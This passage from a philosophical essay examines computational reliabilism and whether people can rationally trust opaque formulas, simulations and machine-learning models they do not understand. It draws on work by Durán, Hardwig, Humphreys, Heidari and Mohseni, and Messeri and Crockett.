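They do need reasons to think the simulation is reliable, and Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such reasons. One is verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements. Another is robustness analysis, which means looking for results that different models share. For example, one simulation of an epidemic in Italy followed individual people, while a coarser one followed regions connected by travel. The epidemic peaked at nearly the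 same time in both, though 5 to 10% more of the population was affected in the coarser model. The other two sources are the history of similar programs, including their failures, and expert knowledge.

These sources differ in strength. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge alone rather weak, although it matters more in fields such as climate science, where data for validation are scarce. Agreement between models can also mislead if the models share a mistake, and the two epidemic models started from the same initial conditions.

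Traditional reliabilists do not require the user to have checked a process, as long as it is in fact reliable. Durán and Formanek require the user to have checked it and to have reasons to trust the checks. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is useless if the program meant to place people at random fails to do so. But each check may then need another check, and they admit that they cannot say where the checking ends. In practice it probably ends with something simple enough for people to check directly, such as a stopwatch reading or a sum done by hand.

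Durán and Jongsma applied the account to AI systems in 2021, and Doboszewski and Elder quote their version. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) argues that accuracy is not enough. Durán's example is a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photos and reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, so it had probably found some real difference between the two sets of photos. But nothing in the network connected faces with what anyone knows about the causes of crime, or even with what counts as a crime. Durán concludes that its output does not justify believing that a person is a criminal.

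He now divides evidence of reliability into three groups. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy and how well a program works when the domain changes. The second is sound use of scientific concepts and theories. The third is whether scientists and other communities have debated, tested and replicated the program's results. He adds that a program may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its output matched the local doctors' judgement.

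These additions make the theory more plausible, but they also require some understanding, because somebody has to know enough about crime or cancer to see whether the program's concepts make sense. Eureqa's equations for the bacterium would have done badly by this standard, because nobody could connect them to cell biology. Skala, the learned density functional, would do better, because it supplies one term in an equation that chemists already understand.

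### Objections to computational reliabilism

Humphreys accepted that people must give up trying to follow every step of a computation, but he thought it was a mistake to judge a program's reliability only by its share of right answers. A single error may be so serious that people should stop trusting the program, even if it hardly changes that share.

Durán answers that users should find out whether such an error was bad luck by running the program again in similar conditions. If the same serious error comes back, the fault is probably systematic. This test may help with a glitch in a computer's memory, but a formula gives the same answer every time, so its errors always come back. The test also can't be used when a rocket explodes, because nobody can repeat the launch. Durán accepts that Ariane 5 needs a different treatment, and attributes such failures to trusting the program for the wrong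 reason.

He also proposes that evidence of reliability should count in a new setting only if the methods behind it are reliable there too. For example, a face-detection program's success on uncovered faces is not a reason to trust it once people start to wear surgical masks. This is a better answer, but it requires somebody to realise that masks matter.

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) raises three challenges, one of which is that an artefact's internal features may be essential to its reliability. Ariane 5 is a good example. No flight of Ariane 4 showed that the module could not handle larger numbers, but an engineer who read the code could have seen it.

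When a reliable program and a reliable person disagree, computational reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that this does not yet settle the problem. Suppose a doctor gets 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, a program gets 90% right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 26 patients in every 100, and the program will be right in 18 of these cases and the doctor in eight. Deferring to the program is the better policy if nothing else is known, but a doctor who could see why the program had reached its answer might recognise some of the eight cases in which it was wrong.

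### Trusting an expert and trusting a formula

Most people who use a formula they can't explain trust that somebody else can. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defended this trust as rational. He believed that relativity was correct, but his losing struggle with freshman calculus made him doubt that he would ever be able to follow the evidence. He argued that a layperson has good reason to believe something if they have good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for it. They can ask other experts whether to trust that expert, but this only lengthens the chain of trust, which must end with somebody who has the evidence to be sound.

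Hardwig requires evidence at the end of the chain, but that evidence need not be an explanation, so his requirement does not rule out trusting a formula that nobody understands. Gosper's matching digits, for example, were evidence for Ramanujan's series even though they did not explain it. People who trust such a formula are still trusting other people, the ones who tested it. Most users have little choice about this. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that ordinary people cannot be expected to assess a machine-learning model's reliability, because doing so takes statistical and computing expertise.

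Hardwig also described how little a scientist may understand of their own results. One particle physics paper from 1983 had 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the right kind. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig suggested that either people can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence themselves, or the community knows something that no single member knows.

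In that collaboration, however, somebody could explain each part of the work. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, think depending on experts is acceptable for this reason. Other people can question experts, dispute their claims and hold them responsible. If no human understands an AI system's result, the whole community has a gap in its understanding. Heidari and Mohseni are replying to Ortmann, who argues that relying on AI requires only established reliability. They allow that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but they consider understanding a separate aim of science.

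The difference between understanding a formula and having only tested it matters most to a user in a new situation, where a specialist may be able to work out whether the formula still applies. People who have only tested it can say only whether they have tried it in similar situations. If they have done so many times, though, their evidence may well be better than a specialist's opinion.

### What understanding adds

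Understanding a formula can show where it stops working before anything goes wrong. For example, someone who understands the usual pendulum formula can tell that it fails for wide swings. Tests would find the same limit, and a machine searching for failures might also find limits that no person would think of. The case for relying on tests is good when they are easy to run, as they are for chip designers who can simulate thousands of layouts. It is much weaker for oil platforms, because builders can't sink platforms to find the limits of their formulas.

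People who understand a formula can also adapt it. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) compares opaque theories to a chess engine's moves, which players trust because the engine wins, though even grandmasters cannot always explain them. He argues that scientists who have only such theories lose much of their ability to extend them and to find new ideas by analogy.

When conditions change, a machine could fit a new formula, as chemists did when they refitted MN15 to give better densities, but it would need data from the new conditions. Someone who knows that g stands for the strength of gravity can calculate a pendulum's period on the Moon without going there, whereas a program that has only timings from Earth would first need timings from the Moon.

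Understanding also exposes errors that good results hide. In a well-known example that Durán mentions, a program for telling huskies from wolves relied on the snow in the background of the pictures. Anyone who knew this would expect the program to mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf. Tests could have revealed the fault only if somebody had thought to include such pictures.

A second machine might do the checking instead. If two checks each miss 1% of errors independently, only one error in 10,000 gets past both. If they tend to miss the same errors, as many as one in 100 may get through. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want a check that does not depend entirely on the systems being checked, and they think this requires human understanding, at least until people can confirm the reliability of AI in some other way. Proof checkers can provide such a check even when nobody understands the proof,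 because people wrote several of them independently and understand how they work.

Somebody also has to answer for the result. Durán describes a patient, Kathryn, whom a program called NarxCare wrongly flagged as a drug user because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Even if the program was usually right, she needed somebody to find out why it had flagged her and correct the mistake. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people generally adopt reliabilism about machine learning implicitly, and its subtitle distinguishes epistemic from moral justification. Kathryn's case shows why the distinction matters, since good evidence that a program is accurate on average does not entitle anyone to ignore a complaint.

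A person can take responsibility for using something they don't fully understand. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium on the same basis. They can answer for the choice of treatment, the evidence from trials and the care of the patient. Heidari and Mohseni accept this, and would let people use a treatment that works while scientists look for the reason, as long as the scientific record labels it as verified but not yet understood. They concede that explaining results that already work takes resources away from finding new ones.

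Heidari and Mohseni also worry that, in the longer term, a community may lose the skills it needs to dispute its machines' results or carry on without them. Science has always lost some skills in this way. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do their statistical software's calculations by hand. Heidari and Mohseni reply that they do not expect every scientist to understand everything, but that the community as a whole should remain able to check and dispute its results.

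### Whether opacity could be permanent

So far, "nobody understands" has meant that nobody understands yet. Humphreys's essential opacity could be permanent, because it comes from human limits. He thought the root cause in computing was speed. A person with enough time could in principle examine every step of a computation that ran slowly enough. But a person who checked one step a second, day and night, for 80 years would get through about 2.5 billion steps, roughly what one processor core can do in a second.

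Neural networks would also be hard to understand even if they ran more slowly. Ratti (2026) explains in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that a network often spreads one feature over many nodes, and each node contributes to many features. People may therefore find nothing inside it that matches a concept they know. In 2017 Alvarado and Humphreys asked whether some of these representations might be "permanently unknowable".

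Chiang (2000), a science-fiction writer, imagined scientists in this position in a short story for the journal Nature. The narrator edits a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Discoveries now come from "metahumans", people whose parents had them genetically modified as embryos, and who exchange results directly between brains. Ordinary people can't receive these transmissions. Human scientists have become interpreters of the metahumans' work. They study poor translations of their papers, take apart their devices, and observe their laboratories from a distance with a portable neutrino detector, which is itself a metahuman device that the human scientists do not understand.

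The story is often relevant to worries like Strogatz's, though its superior scientists are metahumans rather than machines. Its human scientists are not helpless, since experiments have confirmed their interpretation of some ten-year-old papers on genetics. The narrator also hopes for a therapy that would gradually raise an adult's intelligence to the metahuman level. Essential opacity depends on the nature of the person, so such a therapy could end it. The human scientists' progress shows that, even without the therapy, people could fall hopelessly behind in making discoveries and still understand some of them later.

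People can often replace a long computation with a short argument, which is also a good reason to doubt that long results must stay opaque. A computer that adds the numbers from 1 to a billion one at a time takes a billion steps, too many for anyone to follow. Gauss's pairing trick gives the answer, 500,000,000,500,000,000, in one line and shows why it is correct. Similarly, Durán and Formanek point out that mathematicians cannot examine every whole number but can prove statements about all of them by methods such as induction. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also became far shorter within days of its release.

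A simple counting argument shows that this will not work for everything. There are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, so fewer than one in 500 binary strings of a given length has a description at least ten digits shorter than the string itself. If the coefficients of a fitted formula were like a random string, no short formula could reproduce the fitted one exactly. But formulas that describe nature are not random, and an explanation doesn't have to reproduce every digit. A person can understand why a pendulum's wide swings take longer without being able to calculate the exact integral.

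Failure to explain a result does not prove that it can never be understood, since the next attempt may succeed. A more likely danger is that many results will never be understood because nobody has enough reason to work on them.

How much it matters that nobody understands a formula depends on what people want to use it for. In Ratti's example, cancer biologists cannot use a complex machine-learning model to explain which molecules cause what, but they can use it to sort tumours into types, because they can compare its sorting with clinical and laboratory measurements. He also warns that such tools can change what scientists aim for. Scientists who adopt models that are good for classification but poor for explanation may come to value classification more and give up on explanations they could have found.

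### Illusions of understanding

Scientists may also believe they understand a result when they do not. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that AI makes this more likely. People extend their understanding by trusting others who know more, and scientists have begun to treat AI tools as members of the team. Messeri and Crockett fear a kind of science in which "we produce more but understand less".

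One of the three illusions they describe is the *illusion of explanatory depth*, which experimenters had already found in people's understanding of zips and can openers. A scientist who can get an accurate prediction from a model at any time may easily feel that they understand what it predicts.

The *illusion of exploratory breadth* is people's belief that they have considered every testable hypothesis, when they have considered only those their tools can test. Schmidt and Lipson's program could not find the exact pendulum law when it had no sine or cosine. A user who did not know these functions were missing might think the program had searched all possible formulas.

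Scientists under the *illusion of objectivity* believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it actually reflects its developers and training data.

If most scientists adopt the same tools, they may all come to ask the same kinds of questions in the same way. Messeri and Crockett call this a *scientific monoculture*, and think it would make science less inventive and more vulnerable to error. A monoculture would also weaken the argument that a second machine can check the first, because machines with similar training may make similar mistakes. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) begins to study monocultures with simulations.

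Messeri and Crockett think that more accurate and more human-like AI tools may make the problem worse, because scientists will trust them more readily. Their article is an argument, not an experiment on scientists, so it does not show how common these illusions are in research. The experiments on zips and wheels make it plausible that scientists have the first illusion, but people who study a subject for a living may be harder to fool.

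If Messeri and Crockett are right, a formula that everyone knows to be opaque may be safer than one that people wrongly think they understand. Users who know they are relying on tests have a reason to stay within the conditions tested. Those who believe a plausible but wrong explanation may feel free to use the formula outside those conditions, like the person who thinks air resistance is why a pendulum's wide swings take longer.
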